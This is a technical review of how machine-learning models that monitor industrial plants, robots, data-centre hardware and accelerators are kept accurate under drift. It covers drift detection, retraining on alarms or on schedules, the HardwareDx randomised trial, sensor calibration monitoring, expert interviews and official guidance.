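$$\sum_{k\le e}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\left(y_k-\theta^{\mathsf T}z_c\right)^2 + a\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

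Here e is the latest attempt, y_k is 1 if attempt k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and z_c is the list of features at each of the attempt's n_k decision points. The factor ρ, which was 0.999, makes older attempts count slightly less. The last term keeps the weights close to the original ones, θ̄, until there are enough outcomes to justify changing them.

The alarm threshold moves only after successful attempts, since only those can produce a false alarm. A false alarm raises it by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm, which was the target rate. The frozen monitor used the same threshold rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of refitting the last layer.

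Jadhav and colleagues' main measure was the AUC, which they calculated from the peak scores of failed and successful attempts at the same task, using attempts 21 to 60 after each change. The first two rows below are averages over all scored changes, and the others give the learning monitor's AUC minus the frozen monitor's. "Spatial" is a third set of tasks, which they tested with new random starting conditions and a robot model they had fine-tuned themselves.

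| | Long tasks | Kitchen goals | Spatial, new starts | Spatial, own robot model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen monitor | 0.707 | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.663 |
| Learning monitor | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.656 |
| Dimmer light | +0.065 | +0.033 | +0.059 | −0.013 |
| Recoloured objects | −0.047 | +0.064 | +0.058 | −0.018 |
| Moved camera | +0.066 | +0.003 | −0.004 | −0.006 |
| Worn fingers | +0.030 | +0.046 | not tested | not tested |
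| Smaller movements | not tested | not tested | −0.011 | −0.012 |
| Light and objects together | +0.044 | +0.063 | +0.129 | +0.009 |
| Return to normal | +0.024 | +0.094 | +0.002 | 0.000 |

Learning helped with worn fingers but not with smaller movements. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that the approach suits one kind of wear better, because the two kinds never appeared in the same tasks and the researchers give no margins of error for single types of change. In the Spatial tasks they had used to design the method, the gain with smaller movements was 0.038.

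In a fifth test set, which used a different collection of changes, the overall AUC rose from 0.781 to 0.802. Learning therefore helped in four of the five test sets, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. Some simpler monitors did as well or better, including a version without the pull towards the original weights, which scored higher in four of the five. The results are stronger evidence for updating a monitor from outcomes than for this exact formula.

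They also give little support for resetting a monitor when a two-sample test raises an alarm. A monitor that was reset after each alarm from an MMD test was less accurate than the frozen monitor in every set of tasks. In the tasks used for design, the alarms came a median of 17 attempts after the change, and each reset discarded what the monitor had learned.

#### When the change is harmless

The experiments included one harmless change, recoloured walls, but the researchers deliberately left it out of the AUC results. The fifth test set gives some indirect evidence that nearly harmless changes do not seem to mislead the learning monitor. Changes in lighting raised the failure rate only from 13% to 14%, and new backgrounds raised it to 17%. The learning monitor's AUC was higher than the frozen monitor's by 0.004 with the lighting changes and by 0.032 with the new backgrounds.

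In the first 60 attempts after training, before anything changed, the learning monitor's AUC was slightly lower than the frozen monitor's, by up to 0.038. The learning monitor's false alarms stayed close to the 10% target overall, but rose to between 19% and 37% of successes when the light and objects changed together, while the frozen monitor's rose to between 14% and 28%.

#### The feedback it needs

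The monitor needs a label marking each attempt as a success or a failure. If the labels are right, it can't learn to treat a failure as normal, as an autoencoder that updates itself on unlabelled readings can. In simulation, it still worked well when labels arrived five attempts late or when half of them were missing. Wrong labels did more harm. Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the AUC in all five test sets, by up to 0.038.

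A robot's task ends in a visible success or failure, so people can learn within minutes whether a warning was right, while a pump may run for years before anyone finds out. But if the robot is stopped when the alarm sounds, no one learns whether the attempt would have failed. In simulation, withholding half of these outcomes made little difference.

Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four models. After an unannounced switch to another task or model version, the average AUC was 0.54 for the frozen monitor and 0.66 for the learning one. A person had labeled whether each run succeeded. Missing labels mattered more with so few runs, and removing half of the labels lowered the AUC by 0.06. The recordings include no deliberate wear, so the evidence on worn parts comes only from simulation.

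### How new is a withheld fault?

A fault can be missing from the training data and still resemble something in it. In the Tennessee Eastman tests, one withheld fault was an erratic temperature in the condenser's cooling water. The training data included the same kind of disturbance in the reactor's cooling water, so the network may already have learned features that apply to both. But the similarity could also make the new fault easier to mistake for the old one. The benchmark alone can't show which effect would be stronger for a fault nobody has recorded.

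Li and colleagues also left out some of the hardest faults, using faults 3, 9 and 15 neither for training nor as unseen faults. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) describes dropping these three as common practice because they cause no observable change in the average or spread of the readings. Faults in a real plant can't be excluded this way, and a new one could be just as faint.

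Another experiment by Li and colleagues is more convincing on this point. In a simulated chemical reactor, the known faults were steady drifts in measured quantities such as temperature and flow. The two withheld faults were gradual decays of coefficients in the process, a kind of mechanism change absent from training. The method's average accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 70.7% for the best of the older rules.

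The researchers also chose the changes in the robot experiments, setting the strength of each harmful one to bring the failure rate close to 40%. This gives a monitor plenty of failures to learn from. Slight wear that caused one extra failure in a hundred attempts would provide far fewer.

DCASE comes closest to testing how detectors handle unexpected faults, since teams have no examples of faults in the new machine types and can't see the test labels. Its scores are much lower than those on Tennessee Eastman, but background noise and the lack of any fault examples also make it harder, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone.

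A stricter test of fault diagnosis would withhold whole families of faults, such as all those that affect cooling water, and someone other than the method's designers would choose them. It would also combine unseen faults with unseen operating modes. New data-centre hardware can introduce both at once (see "Evidence from operating plants and data centres").

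## Evidence from operating plants and data centres

A new generation of data-centre hardware brings new operating conditions and unseen faults at the same time, and no researcher chooses which ones. Studies of working systems can therefore include changes that benchmark designers never thought of. Researchers study such systems by replaying old records or running a live trial.

In a *replay*, researchers feed stored records to a model in their original order. They can test many monitors on the same history, but nobody acts on the alarms, so they can't tell whether a crew would have repaired anything sooner. In a *live trial*, people or software act on the output, so researchers can measure repair time. But when a robot stops after an alarm, for example, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Comparing similar machines with and without the model solves this problem if the machines that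 get it are chosen at random.

### Retraining on an alarm or on a schedule

Data-centre operators use models to predict which disks or computing jobs will fail. They usually keep these models accurate by retraining them on a schedule. Each retraining needs new labels, and engineers may have to find the cause of a failure before they can label it. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of Failure Prediction Models through Concept Drift Monitoring*, tested whether KS tests on the inputs could show which updates were worth making. They replayed three public datasets:

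| Dataset | Records | Target | Scheduled retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | 7 million disk records from 2015 | disk failure | monthly |
| Google | 625,000 jobs over 29 days in 2011 | job failure | daily |
| Alibaba | 701,000 jobs over two months in 2020 | job failure | weekly |

Of the three detectors tested, one ran the KS test on all the inputs, and another ran it only on the inputs that mattered most to the model. The third used principal component analysis (PCA) to condense the inputs into fewer variables before running the test.

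The researchers trained a model on one period, tested it on the next, and counted a harmful change if the error rate differed significantly between the two. They call this "concept drift", although input shift alone can also change a model's error rate.

On the Google data, the detector using all inputs raised an alarm in 94% of the periods with a change in error and 90% of the periods without one. The other two raised alarms more often when error had not changed. The rates were 100% without a change and 82% with one for the detector using the important inputs, and 70% and 65% for the one using PCA. (The published table swaps the labels for these rates, but the text and the arithmetic show the correct ones.) On the Backblaze data, none of the detectors detected more than 9% of the changes. The Alibaba data had only one period without a change, and all three detectors raised a false alarm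 in it.

The researchers then retrained each model only after an alarm. The table shows each model's AUC and how many labels it used, as a share of the number that scheduled retraining would need.

| Retraining | Backblaze: AUC | Labels | Google: AUC | Labels | Alibaba: AUC | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.92 | none | 0.77 | none | 0.58 | none |
| On schedule | 0.96 | 100% | 0.83 | 100% | 0.62 | 100% |
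| After alarm, all inputs | 0.96 | 100% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.58 | 0% |
| After alarm, important inputs | 0.95 | 72% | 0.81 | 84% | 0.61 | 35% |
| After alarm, PCA | 0.96 | 95% | 0.83 | 89% | 0.60 | 20% |

Retraining helped on all three datasets, and on Alibaba, retraining only after an alarm kept much of the benefit with far fewer labels. However, no detector was best everywhere. The detector that used all inputs found two thirds of the Alibaba changes in the detection test but raised no alarm in the retraining test, so the model it monitored did no better than one that was never updated.

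The study also does not compare its detectors with a schedule that skips the same share of updates without looking at the data. On the Google data, the detector using all inputs triggered 86% of the scheduled retrainings, and skipping one day in seven would have saved about as much. Since the detector's alarms barely distinguished harmful periods from harmless ones, the saving may only mean that daily retraining was more frequent than needed.

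*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, measured the electricity used for training and drift detection. The most energy-efficient suitable detector for each dataset reduced it from 6.3 to 5.9 kilojoules over six months of Backblaze data, from 427 to 394 over two weeks of Google data, and from 191 to 107 over a month of Alibaba data. To achieve these savings, an operator would have to know in advance which detector to choose. On the Google data, the other two detectors used more energy than scheduled retraining because they triggered retraining almost as often and also used energy themselves.

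These amounts of energy are tiny. The Google saving of 33 kilojoules would power a 100-watt lamp for less than six minutes. For models this small, the best reason to avoid retraining is that it saves engineers the work of labelling failures.

### A sintering plant with late laboratory results

Sintering heats fine iron ore until it fuses into lumps. At a steelworks in China, sensors track the raw materials, temperatures and airflow, but operators learn the quality of the product only later, from laboratory tests. In *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026) replayed about seven months of records from this plant, covering 2,283 two-hour production cycles. They trained a neural network on the first 1,500 cycles. The remaining 783 cover about two months.

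The DA-MSDL method computes the MMD between the inputs of the latest five cycles and those of the five cycles to which the model last adapted. If the MMD exceeds 0.05, the method retrains the network's output layer. Above 0.12 it also retrains some of the layers before the output layer, and above 0.2 it retrains the whole network. The newest cycles usually have no laboratory results yet, so the method adds older labelled cycles with similar inputs.

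This can work when the plant returns to conditions it has operated under before, but concept drift is a problem. If a new ore responds differently to the same temperature and airflow, the model learns the old relation from the older cycles and would not learn the new one until the laboratory results arrived.

The table gives R² for each quality measure. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the test period's average scores 0. The transformer, a standard neural network without updates, had the highest average R² among the competing methods.

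| Quality measure | DA-MSDL | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total iron | −0.26 | −2.88 |
| Iron oxide (FeO) | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Silica | 0.66 | −1.19 |
| Lime | 0.47 | −0.29 |
| Basicity | 0.21 | −2.93 |
| Average | 0.23 | −1.54 |

DA-MSDL was much better than the alternatives, but it was useful mainly for silica and lime. For total iron, it did worse than always predicting the average, though nobody would know that average in advance.

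When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the cycles before dividing them into training and test data, DA-MSDL's errors corresponded to an average R² of about 0.76. Part of the difference comes from drift, which shuffling spreads evenly over both sets, and part comes from putting neighbouring, very similar cycles on both sides of the split. Accuracy on shuffled records therefore greatly overstates how well a model will predict a plant's future.

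The experiments also don't establish that the MMD alarms came at the right times. A version of DA-MSDL that updated only after alarms did almost as well as the full method, but the researchers didn't compare it with one that updated equally often on a fixed schedule. Five cycles are also very few for an MMD test. With their formula, if nothing has changed and the readings are independent, the expected value is

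$$E[\mathrm{MMD}^2] = \tfrac{2}{5}\,(1-s),$$

where s is the average similarity between two readings taken under the same conditions. If s is below 0.875, this value already exceeds the 0.05 threshold, and the alarm would then work partly as a timer. Zhao and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate.

They also removed start-ups and shutdowns from the records because these don't represent stable production. That makes the errors easier to interpret but leaves out periods when a model is likely to face unfamiliar conditions. With the same settings, DA-MSDL had a normalised squared error of 0.77 on public records from a wastewater plant, compared with 0.95 for the best competing method.

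### A data-quality system at a Swedish steelworks

The steelmaker Uddeholm remelts steel in furnaces that must first be pumped down to a vacuum, which takes up to 20 minutes per cycle. A model uses the first two minutes of pressure readings to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach, so that staff can stop a bad cycle early. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025), in *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, connected this model to software that scores the quality of incoming data and retrains the model when the distribution of the data changes.

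The published results don't include how long the system ran, but judging by the number of updates at each interval, the test covered roughly 1,500 samples. The results compare predictions with recorded pressures, so they are closer to a replay than to a live trial. They don't show how many bad cycles staff stopped early or how many good ones staff stopped by mistake.

Unlike the sintering study, this one compared updating the model after drift alarms with updating it on a schedule. With the most sensitive detector, the model was updated 20 times and had an average error just under 0.51 and an R² of about 0.94. Updating after every 50 samples took 30 updates and gave an error of nearly 0.58 and an R² of about 0.92. An error about 12% lower with a third fewer updates is some evidence that the alarms came at useful times. But this evidence comes from one process, and the researchers give no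 margin of error for the difference.

They also report that predictions became four times faster, with total processing time falling from 802 to 193 seconds. This speedup probably came from using a trained model to estimate the quality scores instead of calculating them directly, and it isn't evidence of faster drift detection.

The quality score could penalise correct data after an equipment change. It combines five measures, including the shares of missing and anomalous values, and two of the five compare new data with a reference distribution. If Uddeholm fitted a stronger pump, correct readings from it could score badly because they differ from the reference. The software removes low-scoring data from the training set, so it might discard the readings that the model most needs. Updating the reference after each drift alarm reduces this risk, but only if the change triggers an alarm.

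Moderate filtering helped, with the best results at a threshold of 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. At 90, the filter removed too much useful data and errors rose.

### Particle accelerators

Rajput, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators*, report that only a few machine-learning models have gone into operation at particle accelerators, and that even fewer have stayed in use for long. They attribute this to drift, but also describe inadequate software and computing equipment. Their review doesn't count the abandoned models, so it can't show how much each of these problems contributed.

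The data often shift after a long shutdown or maintenance because the equipment has changed. Operators also change beam settings deliberately. Engineers can give the model those settings as inputs, which helps as long as the new settings stay near those in the training data. Unmeasured causes are harder to handle. At the SPEAR3 accelerator, operators often had to correct the beam's path. An investigation found that ambient temperature was the best match among the available signals, which suggested that parts of the machine were expanding and contracting. A model without this input would have lacked important context.

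Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia tested two fault-diagnosis models during normal operation of its main accelerator, which speeds up electrons in superconducting cavities. When one of the newer cavities becomes unstable, the control system records 17 signals from each of the eight cavities in its group. One model identifies the cavity that failed first, and the other classifies the fault. Tennant, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Superconducting radio-frequency cavity fault classification using machine learning at Jefferson Laboratory*, report that the first model was 84.9% accurate and the second 78.2% accurate during a physics run.

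Experts can work out the right answer from the recorded signals, so this test has better labels than most plants do. But an average over a whole run can't show whether the models were getting worse. Accuracy before and after each maintenance period would be more informative. *The Continuous Electron Beam Accelerator Facility at 12 GeV* (2024) describes the software for running the models online as a prototype.

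### HardwareDx, a live trial at Google

HardwareDx is a system that diagnoses faults in Google's AI machines. A single failed machine can stop a training job on thousands of others, so faster repairs are worth a lot of money. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised live trial and describes six months of use in more than 50 clusters of machines.

HardwareDx starts after other software has taken a suspect machine offline. Tests lasting many hours determine whether the machine is healthy. If it isn't, HardwareDx identifies the parts that are probably faulty, a technician repairs the machine, and the tests run again. This continues until the machine passes.

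#### Turning a machine into a graph

Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. HardwareDx represents the parts and their components as nodes in a graph, linked to match their physical connections. Temperatures, error counts and failed tests are also nodes, each attached to the part that produced it. A graph neural network then estimates the probability that each part is faulty. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the software prescribes the next step in a fixed plan for that part. For a processor, the plan is to remove and reconnect it, then replace it, then replace the motherboard.

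The same symptoms can lead to different diagnoses, depending on how a machine's parts are connected. Suppose the tests can't find two of the machine's graphics processors (GPUs). If both are on the same data connection, HardwareDx lists that connection as the likely fault. If they are on separate connections, it lists the GPUs or the board that holds them.

This design also makes the model easier to reuse on new hardware. A conventional model takes a fixed list of inputs, and the list changes with every new machine. HardwareDx first converts each type of node into the same numerical format, so the rest of the network can process machines with different parts and layouts. Engineers need a new converter only for a new type of node.

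#### When an error changes its name

A software update at Google renamed "gpu-pcie-bus-error" to "nvfdpilot-gpu-pcie-bus-error". The fault was the same, but a model that treated each name as a separate category would have had no training data for the new one. This is contextual drift, because the software around the model changed, not the hardware.

HardwareDx uses a language model to convert each name into a list of numbers, so that similar names get similar numbers. The lists for the old and new names had a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Most of what the network had learned about the old name should therefore apply to the new one. One example doesn't show how well the method separates names that look alike but mean different things.

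Removing the language-model features reduced the F1 score from 0.99 to 0.44 on one of Google's TPU (AI chip) platforms, but it also removed most of the information in the symptoms. In a separate test on the same platform, removing the symptoms reduced F1 from 0.97 to 0.35. These experiments show that the model depends on the symptoms, but they don't measure how well it works when symptoms are renamed.

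If HardwareDx can't produce a diagnosis because a software service has failed, the older system of hand-written rules takes over. If a machine has been through too many unsuccessful repairs, the case goes to expert technicians.

#### The randomised comparison

The researchers randomly assigned half of the machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, and 20% of the machines on a newly introduced TPU platform, to HardwareDx. The other machines stayed on the rule-based system, which has hundreds of rules and a large engineering team. In the table, a repair window is one machine's time out of service, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

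| | H100 | New TPU platform |
|---|---|---|
| Repair windows, both groups | 225 | 2,567 |
| Reduction in average repair time | 18.3% ± 7.6% | 16.1% ± 2.6% |
| Reduction in quality-assurance time | 28.3% ± 10.7% | 25.1% ± 2.5% |
| Cases diagnosed automatically: rules | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| Cases diagnosed automatically: HardwareDx | 93.9% | 82.8% |

The quality-assurance figure measures how long it takes to repair enough machines to hand over a cluster, so it depends more on the slowest cases.

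The TPU result is strong evidence that repair time fell, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21% for the reduction. The H100 interval is about 3% to 33%, so the benefit there could be small. Both intervals may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every repair window as independent, although the same machine can return for repair several times. The engineers also used one of HardwareDx's findings to improve the rules, which would have made the difference look smaller if they did so during the trial.

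#### New hardware

Wen and colleagues also tested how quickly HardwareDx became accurate on Nvidia's H200 machines. They first trained it on data from H100 machines, then added H200 data as it became available. The test was a replay that used the same held-out cases throughout. The table gives job accuracy, which scores the diagnosis of each repair job as a whole.

| System | At H200 release | Four months later |
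|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.596 | no comparison |
| Earlier HardwareDx, without H100 training | 0.521 | 0.749 |
| HardwareDx | 0.722 | 0.942 |

Training on the older machines helped. HardwareDx was almost as accurate at release as the earlier version was four months later. The comparison with the rules is probably conservative, because it used the recommendations the rules made at the time of each repair, and engineers were improving the rules throughout.

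Even so, HardwareDx was wrong on more than a quarter of the jobs at release and needed examples from the new machines to reach 0.942. New faults were still appearing, and after six months of development, engineers had seen only half as many kinds of failure on the new platform as on older ones.

The trial tested HardwareDx, a diagnosis model designed to keep working when hardware changes. HardwareDx doesn't detect when its own diagnoses become unreliable. The limit on unsuccessful repairs protects individual machines, but only after technicians have tried the wrong repair several times. An engineer could build a drift alarm from the same records by tracking how often machines pass their tests after the first repair. The result of each repair is known within hours or days, much sooner than in most plants. Wen and colleagues don't report testing such an alarm.

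### Monitoring the relations between sensors in power plants

Engineers have worked on monitoring the relations between sensors in nuclear power plants since at least the 1990s, originally to find sensors that had gone out of calibration. Technicians traditionally check instruments by hand at fixed intervals, even though many are still accurate.

*Similarity-based state estimation* stores a set of past healthy states and estimates what the sensors should read now by averaging the states most like the current one. A simple version is

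$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\right),$$

where x is the current set of readings and the x_i are the stored states. The double bars mean distance, after dividing each sensor's readings by a typical width.

Suppose the software has stored three states of a pump, and the widths are 10 kg/s, 5 kW and 1 bar.

| | Flow | Power | Pressure |
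|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: low load | 80 kg/s | 40 kW | 12 bar |
| Stored: medium load | 100 kg/s | 50 kW | 10 bar |
| Stored: high load | 120 kg/s | 60 kW | 8 bar |
| Faulty pressure sensor: reading | 100 kg/s | 50 kW | 11 bar |
| Faulty pressure sensor: estimate | 99.6 kg/s | 49.8 kW | 10.0 bar |
| New, higher load: reading | 140 kg/s | 70 kW | 6 bar |
| New, higher load: estimate | 120 kg/s | 60 kW | 8 bar |

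A pressure of 11 bar isn't unusual by itself, so a limit on pressure alone would not raise an alarm. But it doesn't fit the flow and power, and only the pressure has a large residual. The monitor also allows the load to vary freely between the stored states. At the new, higher load, the pump is healthy but all three residuals are large, because the software can't estimate a state outside its memory. It would raise false alarms until an engineer added the new state.

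A related method fits a separate relation to each pair of sensors, so ten sensors give 45 relations. A failed sensor can break only the nine relations that include it, which points to that sensor as the source. A new operating mode can break relations throughout the plant.

In 1995 a summary published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concluded that operators could monitor the calibration of sensors while a plant was running. According to *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, a report from the national laboratory PNNL, the NRC accepted the general concept in 2000. EPRI and DOE's *DOE-EPRI On-Line Monitoring Implementation Guidelines* (2003) gave the industry practical guidance, and the NRC hired researchers at the University of Tennessee to help its staff review applications. Yet when PNNL wrote its review, no US plant had received the licence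 amendment needed to use the method for sensor calibration.

PNNL reports that sensors in other countries stayed accurate for longer than the usual calibration interval. This supports the case for fewer manual checks, but neither this finding nor the regulatory history provides a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for monitors that look for faulty sensors.

A plant that replaces manual checks with a monitor has to trust that sensors without alarms are working properly. Suppose four of 100 sensors drift out of calibration, and the monitor raises alarms for three of them and for six healthy ones. Technicians now check nine sensors instead of 100, but one faulty sensor stays in service. Three early warnings may be well worth six unnecessary checks in equipment maintenance, but in a safety system the missed sensor could matter more than the work saved.

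### Counting missed changes

Operators usually investigate alarms but not quiet periods, so they collect examples of successful detections but few of misses. Suppose a monitor raises alarms on 20 days in a year and a crew finds a real problem on 12 of them. The alarms were correct on 60% of those days, but the share of all problems that the monitor detected is unknown.

To estimate that share, the crew could also inspect 30 of the 345 quiet days, chosen at random. If it found a problem on one of them, the best estimate would be about 12 missed days in the year, so the monitor would have detected around half. But the 95% interval would run from fewer than one missed day to about 60. Reliable estimates require many inspections of equipment that seems to be working normally, and few operators want to pay for them.

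Researchers can replay stored, labelled data to count every period in which a model became less accurate. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used such replays to show that some of their detectors failed. But the labels don't record what changed in the plant. In the sintering data, the errors grew over time, and the records don't show whether the cause was new ore, worn equipment or a different way of running the plant.

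Selective reporting makes the published record harder to interpret. Companies have more reason to publish the faults their monitors caught than the ones they missed. Developers of a method can also choose the plant, period and settings used to test it. Each of the main studies in this section had at least one author or operator with an interest in the result, and only HardwareDx had a randomised comparison.

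Google could randomise its trial across thousands of similar machines, but the operator of a city's only water network would have to randomise over time. It could randomly choose weeks in which to hide the drift alarms from staff, provided that hiding them was safe. Important changes are rare, however. If they occurred twice a month, as in the Ericsson data on network sites, a year would provide about 12 changes with visible alarms and 12 without. If the standard deviation of repair times equalled their mean, only a reduction of around 80% in the average repair time would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

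Engineers can test a drift monitor by adding known errors to a copy of the live sensor data, without changing the readings that control the plant. For example, an engineer could increase one pressure reading by 0.5 bar at a random time and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. This would give the detection delay under the plant's real noise, weather and demand, but only for the kinds of error the engineer thought to add.

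## Surveys of practice, official guidance and incident reports

Engineers can test a drift monitor by adding known errors to a copy of live sensor data, but many factories seem to have no such monitor. For *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, Jourdan (2024) interviewed 15 experts on industrial machine learning. Most of those who had seen a deployed model deteriorate said they usually fixed the problem only after it had affected production. One called this a "wait and see" mode.

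### What manufacturing experts monitor

Jourdan interviewed the experts between February and April 2022 for a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They worked for start-ups, smaller firms and large companies, some as in-house staff and others as consultants or software suppliers. Thirteen had at least five years' experience developing machine learning for industry.

Thirteen of the 15 also recognised changing conditions as a significant problem for deployed models, though some didn't know the term "concept drift". Jourdan uses it broadly, for changes in a plant that the training data don't cover. The experts had met five kinds:

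| Source of change | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Sensor drift or poor data quality | 4 |
| New machine or product configuration | 4 |
| Different material properties | 4 |
| Seasonal or time patterns missed during development | 3 |
| Network or hardware failure that cut off a data source | 2 |

The interviews were loosely structured, so these numbers show who brought up a topic, not how common each problem is.

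Three experts described monitoring the input data, for example by comparing recent readings with the training data or by setting simple limits. Two described checking that the machine was still operating under the conditions the model was meant for. Four mentioned tracking the model's errors, but this requires labels, and eight experts said records of faulty products, breakdowns or maintenance were often missing. Factories that lack labels and rely on input monitoring therefore can't detect concept drift unless the inputs shift too.

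Three experts also said that faulty equipment or a network failure sometimes caused the problem. Retraining the model would not fix either, and could teach it to treat the fault as normal. Money is another obstacle. One expert pointed out that the original development contract often doesn't cover monitoring and maintenance.

Jourdan walked the experts through a process model that includes a monitoring phase and asked about reliability at each step. This may have encouraged them to agree that monitoring matters. Their admissions that they often did little of it are more convincing.

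Monitoring the inputs isn't always practical either. Jourdan tested a model that monitors a sieving machine in a pigment factory. The data varied so much between batches that Jourdan chose "passive" detection, which means retraining at set times or after a known event, without testing for drift.

### Using what the plant already knows

Maintenance logs, piping diagrams and operators' memories already contain much of the information that would explain an alarm. Leest and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 peer-reviewed studies that use such context to monitor models. They argue that most monitoring focuses too narrowly on inputs, predictions and labels, because some shifts are harmless and some failures cause no detectable shift. Many organisations use context, but often through improvised rules that engineers record only in chat messages or personal notes.

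The review classifies each use of context along three dimensions:

- **Which element of the system it describes.** The "natural system" is the real-world process that generates the data. The "technical system" is the software that prepares the data, runs the model and acts on its predictions.
- **Which aspect of that element it describes.** This can be its current state, its structure, or the properties it should have.
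- **How someone represents it.** Formal representations include numbers, probabilities and logical rules. Informal ones include diagrams and free text.

Leest and colleagues found 20 combinations of these that each appeared in at least three studies. Their examples come mainly from online retail, finance, healthcare and autonomous vehicles, but three of the combinations translate readily to a plant:

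| Plant record | Element | Aspect | Representation | Name in the review | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance log, coded as numbers | conditions outside the model's inputs | current state | number | exogenous diagnostics | 10 |
| Connection map | the process being modelled | structure | diagram | reference diagrams | 7 |
| Permitted operating range | actions based on predictions | required limits | logical rule | application guardrails | 5 |

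A maintenance log can explain why a flow shifted on the day a crew fitted a larger pump. The reviewed studies that used this kind of context to detect drift mostly used it to find the cause of an alarm or to suppress alarms about changes known to be harmless. In this scheme, a pump belongs to the natural system, as does a robot's broken wheel, because both affect the process that generates the readings. Every reviewed use of the natural system's current state relied on numbers, but a real log is usually free text. An engineer would have to convert the log into numbers, for example with a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when the crew fits the pump. Four studies did use free-text notices, but these concerned changes to data-processing software, such as the renamed error code at Google.

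An engineer can use a connection map to trace a change back to its source. In the three-node grid, a map with live switch positions would show that the 30 MW residual came from line 1-2 opening. If nobody had updated the map since the outage, a faulty meter would seem the likely cause.

How useful a permitted range is depends on which value the software checks. In the three-node grid, a 75 MW limit would catch the overload if the software applied it to the meter reading on the direct line, but not if it applied it to the model's prediction.

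The review catalogues uses of context but doesn't measure how many more failures context helps detect. Ten studies may have used the same kind of context because it works well or because the data were easy to obtain. Leest and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared how well the 20 combinations work, and propose interviews, case studies and a trial with a working team. They also excluded company reports and technical blogs, so practice may differ from what they found. Measured gains from context come from individual experiments, such as those on conditional tests.

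Chen and colleagues make a related argument about digital twins, which are computer models that stay synchronised with a physical system and help to control it. They want researchers to judge a model by how well it works with the sensors, decisions and updates around it, as well as by its own accuracy. But there may be little experience to draw on, because fewer than 10% of the digital-twin studies in a review they cite demonstrated feedback from the model to the physical system.

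### Asking experts what each event would look like

The engineer who receives an alarm often didn't build the model and may know little about the process behind it. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) proposes recording experts' knowledge in advance. The paper draws on two earlier interview studies rather than new interviews. In those studies, engineers relied mainly on people on call, not on automated drift detection.

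In their proposal, experts list events that could make a model unreliable. For each event, they estimate how the inputs would change and how certain they are. When a detector finds an input shift, software compares each scenario with the training conditions by calculating a *Bayes factor*:

$$\text{Bayes factor}=\frac{P(\text{recent data}\mid\text{scenario})}{P(\text{recent data}\mid\text{training conditions})}.$$

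Suppose a flow averaged 100 cubic metres an hour in training, and individual readings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10. An expert expects the average to be 90 (with an uncertainty of 3) on a public holiday and 80 (with an uncertainty of 10) if someone opens a bypass. The latest 25 independent readings average 92.

| Scenario | Expected average | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
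| Public holiday | 90 ± 3 | about 1,400 |
| Open bypass | 80 ± 10 | about 290 |

Both factors are far above 5, the threshold the researchers used in their simulations, mainly because the training conditions fit the new readings badly. The comparison between the scenarios is much less decisive. If both were equally likely beforehand, the holiday is now only about five times as likely as the bypass.

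A fouled meter that read 8% too low would also give an average of 92. If the experts hadn't listed fouling as a scenario, the software would suggest a public holiday. An engineer could check the calendar, but the researchers also allow the software to respond automatically to the top-ranked scenario, which would be riskier here. The comparison starts only after the inputs shift, so the outage in the three-node grid would not trigger it.

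In simulations, the method identified scenarios more accurately when the experts' estimates were close to the truth and confident. The method could still work with a poor estimate if the expert had marked it as uncertain. The researchers have not yet tested whether real experts can provide good enough estimates or whether engineers find the results helpful.

### Official guidance and binding rules

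*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is official advice for operators who connect AI to industrial control systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. To detect drift, they advise operators to log the model's inputs and outputs and set safe operating limits. If performance falls below a chosen level, they recommend that the plant return to control without AI. They also advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real faults occur.

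The agencies' example of monitoring is weaker. In it, a control chart flags unusual values in the predictions of a model that recommends when to take equipment out of service. This could catch erratic predictions, but a model can also be wrong while its predictions look normal, as in the three-node grid. The agencies' advice on staff training includes a better safeguard. They suggest that staff check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Such evidence can reveal a change that the model's inputs don't show.

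The agencies advise operators to test AI systems away from live equipment first. They also suggest passing the systems' recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. This controls changes that the AI proposes, but drift often begins when a crew changes the plant and nobody tells the people who maintain the model. An operator could add a rule that replacing a pump triggers a check of every model that uses its readings. The inventory of AI components that the agencies recommend would make those models easier to find.

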